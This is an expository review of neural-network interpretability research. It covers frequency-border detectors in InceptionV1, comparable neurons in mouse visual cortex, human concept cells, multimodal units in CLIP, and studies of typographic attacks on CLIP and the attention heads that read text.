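*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) described 15 units in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer that respond when an image is finely textured on one side and smooth on the other. Fine texture has a high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness rises and falls many times over a short distance, and smooth or blurred areas have a low one. The next layer, which contains the boundary detectors that share a branch with the curve units, draws on these units. In 2026, neuroscientists reported cells with a similar division in the visual cortex of mice.

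### A feature nobody was looking for

Curves were in some ways an easy case. Physiologists had already found curve cells in animals, and it is not hard to guess how a network might build a curve detector from edges or why one would be useful. Schubert and colleagues worried that their methods might work only on intuitive features, in which case success with curves would be weak evidence that the methods would work on the rest of the network. They had not expected units that detect a change in frequency, and found them while cataloguing the early layers.

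Wishful thinking is also less likely to produce such a feature. Someone who expects curves can see them in an ambiguous image, but nobody was hoping to see a border between fine and smooth texture. A search that started from a list of concepts, such as Network Dissection's, would probably have missed these units too, because its labels describe what occupies a region of an image, while these units respond to how two neighbouring regions differ. But the researchers chose the name after looking at the images that activated the units most strongly, so they needed further tests that could have proved it wrong.

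Feature visualization gave images with fine detail on one side and little on the other. When the researchers added the diversity term used for the curve units to the visualization of unit 136, every image still showed this contrast in frequency. The photographs that activated the unit most included the lattice of a microphone and the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird, both in focus against a blurred background. They also included the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. The unit therefore responds to some changes in texture where no object ends, so "boundary detector" would be the wrong label.

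The researchers then drew artificial images with a fine pattern beside a coarse one. They varied the orientation of the pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that their findings along one axis held along the other. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 units covered the full circle, much as a family of curve units does.

This is good evidence about what activates the units strongly. At lower activations, the evidence is weaker than it is for curve detectors, because nobody labelled images sampled from across a unit's whole activation range. Nobody has measured how often the units fire weakly for something else, or how many frequency borders they miss in ordinary photographs.

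### Two textures with opposite signs

A network could build a high-low frequency detector in at least two ways. The previous layer, conv2d2, might already contain units that respond to a texture border at a given orientation, and the detector could combine several of them along a line. Or conv2d2 might contain units that respond to fine or smooth texture regardless of orientation, and the detector's orientation could come from how those units are arranged in space.

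The weights fit the second design better. For unit 110, most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 either excite the unit on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The same two groups of conv2d2 units appeared for all the detectors, with their positions rearranged to match each orientation. One group seemed to respond to fine textures and the other to smooth ones.

To check the grouping, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). This method approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns and forbids negative entries in them, so the patterns can add up but never cancel. The researchers used a one-sided version, which applies the restriction to the list of earlier units and lets the spatial weights take either sign:

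W(u, p) ≈ h(u) · s_H(p) + l(u) · s_L(p)

Here W(u, p) is the weight from earlier unit u at position p in the filter. The nonnegative numbers h(u) and l(u) give the unit's share in each of two factors, and s_H and s_L give where each factor excites or inhibits the detector.

An invented detector has four inputs and two positions, left and right. Two inputs respond to fine texture, with weights of +4 and +2 on the left and −4 and −2 on the right. The other two respond to smooth areas, and their weights are the same but with opposite signs. NMF puts the first pair in one factor, with shares of 1 and 0.5 and spatial weights of +4 on the left and −4 on the right. It puts the second pair in the other factor, with the same shares and the signs of the spatial weights reversed. If each input outputs 1 wherever its texture is present, an image that is fine on the left and smooth on the right gives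 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 12. An image that is fine all over gives 4 + 2 − 4 − 2 = 0. An image that is smooth on the left and fine on the right gives −12, which the network turns into zero.

The example needs two patterns only because shares are restricted to non-negative numbers. If they could be negative, a single pattern, "fine minus smooth", would reproduce all eight weights. The real spatial factors were also close to mirror images of each other, so the method is partly responsible for there being two. Which units were grouped together is more informative than the number of factors.

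The researchers tested this with images of a single frequency, shown at different rotations. The combination of units in one factor responded to high frequencies and the combination in the other to low frequencies, both mostly regardless of orientation. The five largest shares ranged from 0.93 to 0.55 in the high-frequency factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency factor. Each detector is therefore built from factors that are spread over several units, even though the detector itself is a single unit. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, this is complex localization, with the subfunctions assigned to groups.

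Some details fit less well. Unit 181 of conv2d2 already responds to texture contrasts and has its own spatial layout. If detector 70 used that layout, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, unit 181 contributes much like the plain high-frequency units, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The high-frequency factor also responds a little to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colours fill the fine-textured side of the synthesized images. A patch of the right colour might therefore add to a detector's activation without any change in frequency, which would make the detector slightly less pure.

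As with the curve units, Schubert and colleagues merged the weights on either side of a compression step. That step resembles a factorization, so it may have made the two factors look cleaner than they otherwise would. The researchers noted this and found similar factors in networks without such a step.

### One clue to a boundary among several

The researchers ranked the units in the next layer, mixed3b, by the overall size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries of some kind. Elsewhere in the layer, the detectors contribute to units for bumps, hourglass shapes, line-like and curve-like shapes, and a few textures.

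Unit 345 of mixed3b combines several clues to detect vertical object boundaries. It receives excitation from high-low frequency detectors, edge detectors, colour-contrast units and units that respond where a line ends. An in-focus bird against blurred leaves might provide all of these clues, while a red cup in front of an equally smooth green wall would provide an edge and a colour contrast but no change in frequency.

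Unit 345 also has similar weights from detectors that prefer fine texture on the left and from those that prefer it on the right. It therefore uses the group to detect a change in frequency across a vertical line, regardless of which side is finer. Each detector's label is more specific than this use because it also specifies the side.

The detectors also inhibit another boundary unit, number 314. Some of their weights to it are strongly negative at angles where the object should continue without a break, so a change in frequency there counts as evidence against the shape that unit 314 responds to.

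All of this evidence comes from reading weights, which show how the detectors can affect later units. Frequency changes and edges often occur in the same places, so the weights don't show how much each contributes to a boundary unit's activation on real photographs. Ablating the 15 detectors and measuring the change in unit 345 would separate the two contributions, but Schubert and colleagues did not report doing this.

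### The same family in other networks

The researchers found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet. These were individual units, not combinations chosen to imitate the ones in InceptionV1. In each network they formed a family that covered every orientation, 29 to 33 per cent of the way through the network's layers. The agreement is looser than these figures suggest, because AlexNet has so few layers that moving one layer up or down would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

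The circuit also recurred in other networks. NMF on the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet again gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor with nearly opposite spatial weights, and a version of AlexNet trained on Places had candidate detectors for three orientations. This evidence is broader than the curve project's anecdotal evidence from other networks, and because the circuit recurs, it is harder to attribute the match to a chance likeness between images. Schubert and colleagues also wondered whether frequency detection might be common in natural vision too, since photographers and virtual reality designers already use blur as a depth cue.

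### Images made for single neurons in mice

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) studies which stimuli neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) prefer and which changes in those stimuli they tolerate. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Its classic simple cells respond to stripes of one orientation at an exact position, while its classic complex cells respond to the same stripes even when they shift sideways. Researchers found these tolerances by testing stripes, but Ding and colleagues wanted a method that did not require guessing the stimulus in advance.

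In the 2026 study, researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs for half a second each while recording thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. On photographs kept out of training, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after correction for noise in the neurons. The researchers could then use this "digital twin" to run feature visualization on a living cell, by adjusting an image until the model predicted the cell's strongest response.

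One best image shows a preference but no tolerance, so for each neuron they also made a set of 20. They adapted a method from *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), which had used it on the artificial network VGG-19. That study found a spectrum of units. At one end were texture detectors, such as a unit that responded to a dark grid wherever its lines fell, and at the other were shape detectors, such as a unit for a circular form in the lower half of its field. The version for mice minimizes

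mean of max(0, 0.85 − r_i / r_best) − λ · d_min

where r_i is the predicted response to image i, r_best the response to the best image, and d_min the distance in pixels between the two most similar images in the set. Any image that falls below 85 per cent of the best response adds a penalty, and the last term pushes the images apart. Using the smallest distance, and not the average, prevents the set from collapsing into a few clusters of near-duplicates.

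The next day the researchers showed the images to the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75 per cent of the response to the best image, fairly close to the 85 per cent in the model. As a control, the researchers altered the best image in random directions, keeping the results closer to it than any of the varied images were. These control images produced only 55 per cent of the response to the varied ones, so the neurons evidently tolerated particular changes rather than any small change.

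Many neurons had a receptive field, the patch of the visual scene a neuron responds to, with two distinct parts. The neuron responded to any crop of a preferred texture in one part, but needed a fixed pattern in a fixed place in the other. The researchers tested this description by building new images with the fixed part copied from the best image and the rest filled with random crops of texture. These were 86 per cent as effective as the original varied images, while images made entirely of texture were 31 per cent as effective. Blanking the fixed part of the best image left 74 per cent of the response, and blanking the textured part left 33 per cent.

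The textured part also had the higher spatial frequency in about 77 per cent of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, and the lower in about 5 per cent. Ding and colleagues suspected that the cells help to find the edges of objects. They took bird photographs with hand-drawn outlines, filled bird and background with different stripes, and looked for the crop that should activate each neuron most strongly. For 99 per cent of the neurons, that crop contained a boundary. The two sides differed in frequency alone for 39 per cent of neurons, in orientation alone for 22 per cent and in both for 38 per cent. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded most strongly to a single set of stripes. These boundary experiments took place in the digital twin, so their results are predictions about the mice.

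### How close the match is

Ding and colleagues expanded the comparison with artificial networks in a revision of their paper, then cut it back for publication. The abstract of the first version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), did not mention artificial units. In the abstract of the April 2025 revision, they wrote that similar patterns excite certain artificial units, and took this to suggest "universal visual representations" in both kinds of system. In the discussion, they described a "striking resemblance" to the detectors in InceptionV1. The published abstract omits the claim, but in the discussion they still write that the property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be common to biological and artificial vision.

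The evidence supports the more modest wording. Both kinds of cell have a receptive field with a finer side and a coarser side, and both seem to respond well to the edges of objects. But the coarse side of a mouse neuron responds to a particular pattern at a particular place, whereas the low-frequency factor in InceptionV1 responds to low frequencies in general. The mouse neuron's textured side is selective too. When the researchers filled it with another neuron's texture, the response fell to 74 per cent.

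Another difference is that frequency defines a family of 15 of the 256 units in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer, whereas in mice it is a tendency across most of the neurons studied, and a weak one on natural images. Raising the frequency on the textured side went with a stronger predicted response in 65 per cent of neurons, but the median correlation was only 0.09, compared with −0.14 on the fixed side. The two-part division is also a matter of degree, since mouse neurons lie along a continuum between simple and complex cells.

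No single experiment has compared the two. Ding and colleagues compared their neurons with a published description of high-low frequency detectors, but did not measure the detectors. Running their striped bird images through InceptionV1, or showing mice the drawings that varied orientation and frequency ratio, would test the similarity fairly directly.

There is also no mouse counterpart to the circuit in the weights. The researchers did use a dataset that maps the synapses between recorded neurons, and found that neurons tolerate more variation than the neurons that send them input. On their index, the average increase in tolerance was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for nearby pairs with no synapse, a small difference. The finding is consistent with the idea that cells build up tolerance in stages, but it doesn't show whether a two-part neuron receives its fine and coarse inputs from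 separate groups of cells, as the artificial detectors do.

### Neurons with a preferred and a non-preferred feature

Ding and colleagues looked for images that excite a neuron to at least 85 per cent of its strongest response. In the model, only 0.006 per cent of 41 million crops from photographs reached that level. A description based on such images covers only the extreme top of a neuron's range, the same limitation that dataset examples have in artificial networks.

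For *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025, published in eLife in 2026), Franke, Karantzas and colleagues recorded from V1 and two neighbouring visual areas in mice, and from V1 and a later area, V4, in macaques. They again trained digital twins, then searched large collections of photographs for the images that should excite each neuron least, as well as those that should excite it most.

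Some neurons stay almost silent until a rare preferred image appears, as the traditional idea of a detector requires. Many others fire steadily even at a blank grey screen, and images can raise or lower their activity. For these neurons, the least exciting images had as much in common with one another as the most exciting ones did. A neuron might fire faster for one texture and fall below its resting rate for a certain kind of contour. The researchers saw no consistent relationship between the two features, which were not simple opposites. In macaque recordings, the images predicted to produce the least activity did tend to push these neurons below their resting rate, but the examples from mice rest on the model's predictions.

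Calling such a neuron a "detector of X" leaves out the feature that lowers its firing rate. The selectivity test checks whether X is present when the unit fires, which assumes that the unit is normally silent and that its silence carries no particular information. But a neuron with a steady resting rate is always firing, and a drop in that rate is also informative. Franke and colleagues describe its response as a position on a continuum between two features. In V4, similarity to both the most and the least exciting images predicted such a neuron's response better than similarity to either alone, although together they explained only about 23 per cent of the variation.

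The units in InceptionV1 are closer to neurons that are silent at rest, because the network sets every negative total to zero. A high-low frequency detector is strongly inhibited when its preferred arrangement is reversed, but its output is then the same as for a blank wall. The network needs another unit to signal the reversed arrangement, which helps to explain why the family covers the full circle of orientations. A neuron with a high resting rate could in principle signal both arrangements. An artificial unit could too if its bias kept it active on most images, but the images that excite it most would then reveal only one of its two features.

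## Multimodal neurons in CLIP, from 2021

In March 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported finding units in CLIP, a system OpenAI had announced two months earlier, that seemed to respond to what an image is about. The detectors in InceptionV1, by contrast, respond to how something looks. One CLIP unit fired for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider".

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length. Training on captioned images from the internet adjusts the weights so that the two lists point in similar directions when an image and a caption belong together, and in different directions when they do not. To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence for each option, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the sentence whose list is closest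 to the photograph's. The image network is a ResNet, which is convolutional, in some versions and a vision transformer in others.

### One subject in photographs, drawings and words

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the last convolutional layer of the image network in four CLIP models. They focused on RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet with about 2,560 units in that layer. Besides using feature visualization and dataset examples, they recorded which pictures of English words activated each unit most. Here, a unit that "responds to text" is a unit in the image network that responds to writing in a picture, without any involvement of the text network.

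The researchers compared CLIP's units with a face detector from InceptionV1, which responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. Many of CLIP's units responded to photographs, drawings and text. They included units for regions of the world, emotions, religions, holidays, brands and famous people. A unit for yellow also responded to the words "banana" and "lemon".

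Ordinary feature visualization works poorly on such units because it tends to show only one kind of preferred image or to blend several into nonsense. Goh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's earlier layers to recognize a theme, such as faces or text, and steered the synthesized image towards that theme. This can reveal a response that the usual procedure misses. But an image steered towards text contains text partly because of the steering, so responses to real photographs and printed words are better evidence of what the unit detects.

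The team examined a sample of 50 units to estimate how common interpretable ones were. They judged 38 (76 per cent) interpretable, nine (18 per cent) polysemantic and three (6 per cent) uninterpretable. Because the sample was so small, the share of interpretable units in the layer could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. The researchers also judged the units themselves, while later studies asked outside raters about CLIP's features.

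Units described as interpretable could still respond to more than one thing. A unit for Barack Obama also fired weakly for Michelle Obama, and a unit for morning fired weakly for breakfast. Goh and colleagues compared the units to topics, which group things that tend to come up together. Polysemantic units often responded to oddly linked subjects. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, as if similar spelling had linked the three and the unit had then come to respond to pictures of each. The researchers could not rule out coincidence, and they mentioned superposition as another possible explanation.

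### Concept cells and grandmother cells

Goh and colleagues presented their units as counterparts of cells in the human brain. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues described these cells in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They recorded from eight people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory that includes the hippocampus. The researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. A few hours later, they showed several views of whatever had excited a cell.

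They recorded 993 units, each either a single cell or a small group of cells whose signals they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. One cell fired for photographs of Halle Berry, for a drawing of her and for her written name. It also fired for pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for other people in that role. Only eight of the 132 units responded to a person and to that person's name but to no other name. Later recordings by the same group, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, included a cell that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her name, both written and spoken. It also fired, less strongly, for Whoopi Goldberg.

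Journalists soon asked whether these "concept cells" were grandmother cells. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces that idea to the neuroscientists Konorski and Lettvin in the 1960s. In the strictest version of the idea, one cell stands for one person, responds to nothing else and has no duplicate. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected this reading of their results. Eight of their 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object, and half an hour of recording could test only a tiny part of what a cell might respond to.

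They also thought they had found the right pictures too easily. If each cell responded to just one of 10,000 familiar people and things, a set of 94 pictures would include the right one for a given cell less than 1 per cent of the time. With about 47 units per session, they would have found nothing in most sessions, so each cell probably responds to more than one thing. The best-known cell, which fired for Jennifer Aniston, also turned out to fire for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

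There also seem to be many cells for each concept. *When shared concept cells support associations* uses an estimate that about 0.23 per cent of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe help represent any one concept. In a region of a million neurons, 2,300 cells would help represent Halle Berry. If membership were random, about five of them (0.0023² × 1,000,000) would also help represent any other given concept. On this estimate, the cells fail the exclusivity test by a wide margin.

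Whether concept cells should be called grandmother cells remains in dispute. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, describes grandmother cells as an idea that never succeeded, and reads the recordings as evidence of sparse coding, in which a small group of cells represents each thing. *Commentary: The Value of Failure in Science* (2020) replies that concept cells and grandmother cells have the same definition, since both respond to one thing however it is presented. The commentary adds that a cell with a meaning of its own cannot belong to a population code. But a cell could respond reliably and selectively to Halle Berry while 2,000 others did too. Whether it counts as a grandmother cell depends on whether the name requires only that the cell be selective or also that no other cell respond to the same thing.

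A recent study proposed that some concept cells respond to people who look alike rather than to people the patient associates with one another. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that this study showed each picture only once and counted weak responses. The cells also responded after about 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual processing. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that fired for photographs of Mr. T, for his written name and for Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone, though all three acted in *Rocky* films. Visual similarity cannot explain a response to a written name, in a brain or in CLIP, but it could still explain some of the weaker responses to other people's faces.

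Like concept cells, CLIP's units respond to a subject across different kinds of picture and respond more weakly to associated subjects, but their roles probably differ. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe can generally still perceive pictures, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggested that concept cells help to form memories. CLIP's units, by contrast, lie on the only path from the image to the output. Training also rewards the image network for anything that helps to match a caption, so responses to written words are less surprising in CLIP than in the brain.

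### What strong and medium activations mean

Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images that activated one such unit to different degrees. As with curve unit 379, the person who labelled the images could not see the activations. More than 90 per cent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. Such activations are extremely rare, so the researchers had to search through millions of images to find enough examples of the strongest ones.

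The unit also responded to caricatures of Trump and to hats with his slogan. It fired more weakly for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. In photographs of 11 public figures speaking at a microphone, the unit's median response to each person roughly followed how closely the researchers associated that person with Trump.

This is strong evidence of selectivity at high activations. As with unit 379, it is weaker evidence of coverage, because any pictures of Trump that failed to activate the unit would be lost among the far more numerous images near zero. The microphone photographs provide a little evidence of coverage because the researchers chose them by name, not by activation. But they kept only clear views of each face, which are the easiest cases.

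Pictures of Martin Luther King Jr and rainbow flags pushed the unit well below zero, before the network set negative values to zero. Only four images in the labelled sample concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers searched for 20 more without checking the activations first, and these gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Later layers receive only a zero for such images, as they do when a high-low frequency detector is shown its reversed arrangement.

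A unit for East Africa is harder to describe with a single label. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for it. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, while medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of people in the picture. They suggested that a person's appearance is weak evidence of a region but is present in every picture of people, whereas a flag is strong evidence but rare. On that account, the unit has one function and uses two kinds of evidence. Someone who looked only at the top images would label it "East African flags and names" and miss what it responds to most of the time.

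A unit's coverage can also depend on which other units exist. A unit for Europe fired for the names of European cities, but the general unit for the United States usually did not fire for places covered by a more specific unit, such as the one for the West Coast. A researcher who tested the United States unit on pictures of Los Angeles might conclude that it was a poor detector, without realizing that the West Coast unit covered that city.

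### People, places and emotions without their own unit

CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with a combination of units, often units for related subjects, rather than a dedicated unit for each person. For example, the Trump unit's weaker response to Pence helps to represent Pence. The unit's weak activations therefore seem useful, so "Trump detector" is an incomplete description of its function.

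The researchers also found no unit for San Francisco, although OpenAI's announcement of the work reported that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in the city, and sometimes the neighbourhood. Nor did the city seem to break down into units for "California" and "city". The researchers suspected that the information lay in a direction across many units or in some more complicated structure. Without a candidate unit or a short list of parts, both direct and complex localization are hard to apply here.

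Emotions broke down more neatly. To see how, Goh and colleagues simplified the last step of CLIP, in which the two networks meet. If x stands for the activations of the image units, t for the text network's output and W for a table of learned weights, the match between an image and a sentence is roughly

match = xᵀWt / (|x| · |t|)

For a fixed sentence, Wt is a list with one weight for each image unit. The researchers calculated these lists for sentences such as "I am feeling bored" and looked for the few units that best distinguished the emotions. In the results, "bored" combined a unit for relaxation with one for grumpiness, "jealous" combined success and grumpiness, and "surprise" combined celebration and shock.

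Suppose each of those units has a weight of 1 in its sum, and an image activates the relaxed unit at 3, the grumpy unit at 2 and the success unit at 0. Before dividing by length, "bored" scores 3 + 2 = 5 and "jealous" scores 0 + 2 = 2. The grumpy unit adds 2 to both scores, so the difference comes from the relaxed unit. This is complex localization, since each emotion depends on a few units and each unit contributes to several emotions. However, the published sums are simpler than the real ones, because the method favours short lists and the researchers removed by hand the units that responded to pairs of letters.

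Some units helped represent emotions without being emotion units. A unit that responded mainly to jails contributed to "persecuted", and one that responded most to question marks contributed to "curious". Other sums of units revealed stereotypes. "Confident" included a unit for overweight people, and "pressured" included one for Asian culture.

The team also trained a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories that used a sum of only about three units for each category. The right category was among its five best guesses for 56.4 per cent of images, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing, so a few units carry a lot of information. But the linear classifier from the team's other experiments got the right category on its first guess, a harder task, for 74.2 per cent of images. Much of CLIP's information about an object must therefore lie outside the three chosen units.

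Even the short sums shared units, because a thousand categories with three units each require about 3,000 weights, and the layer has fewer units than that. One unit for birds counted towards bald eagles, magpies and storks, and one for dogs counted towards huskies and border collies. The classifier was also a new addition to the network, like those that Zhou and colleagues attached to scene networks, so it does not show how CLIP itself uses the units.

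### Raising a unit and adding written labels

Two of the experiments tested whether units had causal effects, rather than only recording their activations. In one, the researchers fed the network a blank image and raised the activation of the most important unit in each of their published emotion sums. This increased the match with the corresponding emotion word.

Goh and colleagues did this to check the simplified formula, and it serves that purpose well. It also shows that a single unit can push the output in the expected direction. It does not show how much the unit matters when CLIP processes a photograph of a bored person, because dozens of other units would also be active. They did not report switching the unit off on real photographs.

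The other experiment tested misleading written labels, which the team called typographic attacks. They expected these labels could change how CLIP classified an object because many units responded to words as well as objects. When they printed "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, the classifier's probability for "pizza" reached 83.7 per cent, and its probability for "chihuahua" fell from 17.5 to 1.5 per cent. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

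To measure the success rate, they added text at the same eight places to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted a success when the target category became the most likely one and had not been so before. These are four of the attacks:

| Added text | Target category | Pixels changed (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59 | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33 | 62.2 |
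| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44 | 46.5 |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99 | 36.4 |

The "trash" and dollar-sign attacks came from looking at single units. One unit responded to waste containers and to the words "trash" and "garbage", and another responded to piggy banks, the word "price" and dollar signs. OpenAI described the dollar-sign attack as fooling the model into classifying a dog as a piggy bank by forcing this second unit, the "finance neuron", to fire.

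The experiment does not support such a specific claim. The researchers printed dollar signs over a picture of a dog, which can alter the activation of every unit in the layer. The finance unit helped them guess which text would work, which is evidence that its label is useful. But they found other effective texts, including "rifle", "pizza" and "shark", by trying short ImageNet category names one after another, without considering any unit. Singh and Krishna's method from the radar study would be a better test. Researchers would hold the finance unit at its value for the unaltered picture, add the dollar signs, and check whether the model still classified the dog as a piggy bank.

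### Units that turn images into words

CLIP learns from images and captions together, which might be why its units respond to both. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for multimodal units in a system whose parts had learned separately. The system joined BEIT, an image network trained without any text, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single layer of weights learned to turn BEIT's output into input that GPT-J could use to write captions, while GPT-J's own weights stayed the same.

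The words closest to the connecting layer's output described the images no better than words picked with random vectors, so the translation from images into words took place inside GPT-J, not in the connecting layer. To find units involved in the translation, the researchers took the first noun in each caption and scored every unit by multiplying its activation by its estimated effect on that noun. They then worked out which words a unit's output weights made more likely. Unit 2019 in layer 14, for instance, was active on pictures of horses and raised the probability of "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

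They then ablated units in order of score. Removing up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring units lowered the probability of the noun by 80 per cent on average, while removing the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers hardly changed it. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 such units each, so 6,400 is about 1.4 per cent of the total.

The result is good evidence that the system uses these units, but it involves thousands of them rather than one unit for "horse". Some may not be specific to the picture. The published lists of top units for unrelated images share several units whose associated "words" are meaningless fragments, so part of the drop may come from units that contribute to any caption.

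"Multimodal" also has a different meaning here. CLIP units are called multimodal because they respond to a subject in both photographs and writing, whereas these units respond to a picture and make a related word more likely. An experimenter who never looked at their output weights would take them for ordinary object detectors.

### What a single CLIP unit adds to the output

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) set out to measure what individual units contribute to CLIP's final description of an image. They studied versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer. In each layer of the transformer, attention heads move information between patches of the image, and units then process each patch separately. An extra position, the class token, collects information about the whole image, and CLIP's output comes from it.

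Ablating one of these units reveals little because other units compensate for it, and its direct contribution to the output is negligible. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated what they called the second-order effect, which is a unit's contribution to the output through later attention heads. These heads take what the unit added to the patches and carry it to the class token. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 on one patch and 1 on another, and a later head gives those patches weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Through that head, the unit adds 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7 times a fixed direction to the output. The full second-order effect is the sum of these contributions over all later heads.

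Each unit's second-order effect was large on fewer than 2 per cent of images. When the researchers replaced the small effects of all the units in a layer with their averages, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. When they instead replaced only the effects on the 100 images where each unit's effects were largest, accuracy dropped considerably. The experiment also showed that ablating units can understate their importance, because later layers compensate. Replacing the activations of one late layer with their averages left an accuracy of 52.3 per cent, while replacing the layer's second-order effects with their averages left 29.6 per cent.

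Gandelsman and colleagues broke each unit's direction down into words and found that many units served several unrelated concepts. One pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect included boats and cars. A unit can therefore matter on very few images, and push the output in roughly one direction, without being a detector for a single concept.

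This sharing can cause classification errors. The researchers took the 100 units most relevant to telling two categories apart and looked for unrelated words that these units tied to the wrong category. They then used an image generator to draw the right object together with the things those words named. On average, CLIP classified 22.7% of such pictures of dogs as deer, compared with 0.3% when the words came from 100 random units. The error rates for the other four pairs of categories were between 5% and 8%, so the weakness is real but usually modest.

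These results concern transformers, whereas Goh and colleagues studied ResNets. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, returned to ResNets with a larger model than RN50x4. In that model, a single set of attention heads follows the last convolutional layer and combines its positions into one output. Bu and Gandelsman separated each unit's contribution by head.

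When Bu and Gandelsman allowed each unit only one direction in the output, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7 to 66.9 per cent, and even four directions per unit did not quite restore it. With one direction for each unit-head pair, accuracy stayed at 70.7 per cent. One unit, for example, responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one particular head was largest for clothing with butterflies on it. A unit's effect therefore depends on which head passes it on, and a label based only on activations leaves that out. Like units, pairs could still respond to unrelated things. Bu and Gandelsman found far more pairs than units whose top images closely resembled one another, but there are also far more pairs in total, because each unit forms one with every head.

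### Which parts of CLIP read text

Researchers have since looked for the components behind typographic attacks, mostly among the attention heads of transformers. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed a wrong label on each photograph in a large set and trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object and the printed word from the class token. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. The attention heads added both kinds of information, and the MLP layers tended to make both harder to read out.

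The researchers then ranked the heads by how much attention each gave to the text in an image. Starting from the top, they switched off heads whose removal made CLIP more resistant to wrong labels, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by one percentage point. The final sets contained at most 10.1 per cent of a model's heads. Removing them raised accuracy by up to 22 points on a version of ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, with wrong labels added to the images. Hufe and colleagues also left the heads in place and varied how much attention they gave to the image. The attacks grew stronger as this attention increased.

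Because the intervention works in both directions, it is better causal evidence than the original attacks, which changed only the picture. It locates the transfer of written words to the class token in a group of heads. Units could still have a part in reading, because the researchers changed only what the heads sent to the class token. Units could have turned letters into words at the patches before a head transferred them. That would fit the route Gandelsman and colleagues measured, from units through heads to the output.

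Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, examined the attention heads in the last fifth of the layers of five CLIP models. They split each head's output into many directions and scored the head in two ways. The first score measured how similar the images associated with each direction were. Images that share only text look very different, so a low score suggests that the head responds to text. The second measured how much each direction was strengthened by attention to text in the image. In late layers, the two scores gave largely the same split between heads that process text and heads that process objects.

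Liu and colleagues switched off only the heads at one extreme of a score and did not label the intermediate ones. When they chose heads by the first score, average accuracy on one set of photographs with misleading labels rose from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for the heads that *Dyslexify* selected. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 81.5 to 80.5 per cent.

In the largest model, the loss on ordinary photographs reached 2.9 points, but it shrank to 0.4 when the researchers suppressed a head only on images where it was unusually active. The heads may therefore have a second function unrelated to text. However, a model that can no longer read also loses the text on bottles, shop fronts and road signs, which is a legitimate clue to what an ordinary photograph shows.

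## Tests of the images and labels used to interpret units, 2021 to 2026

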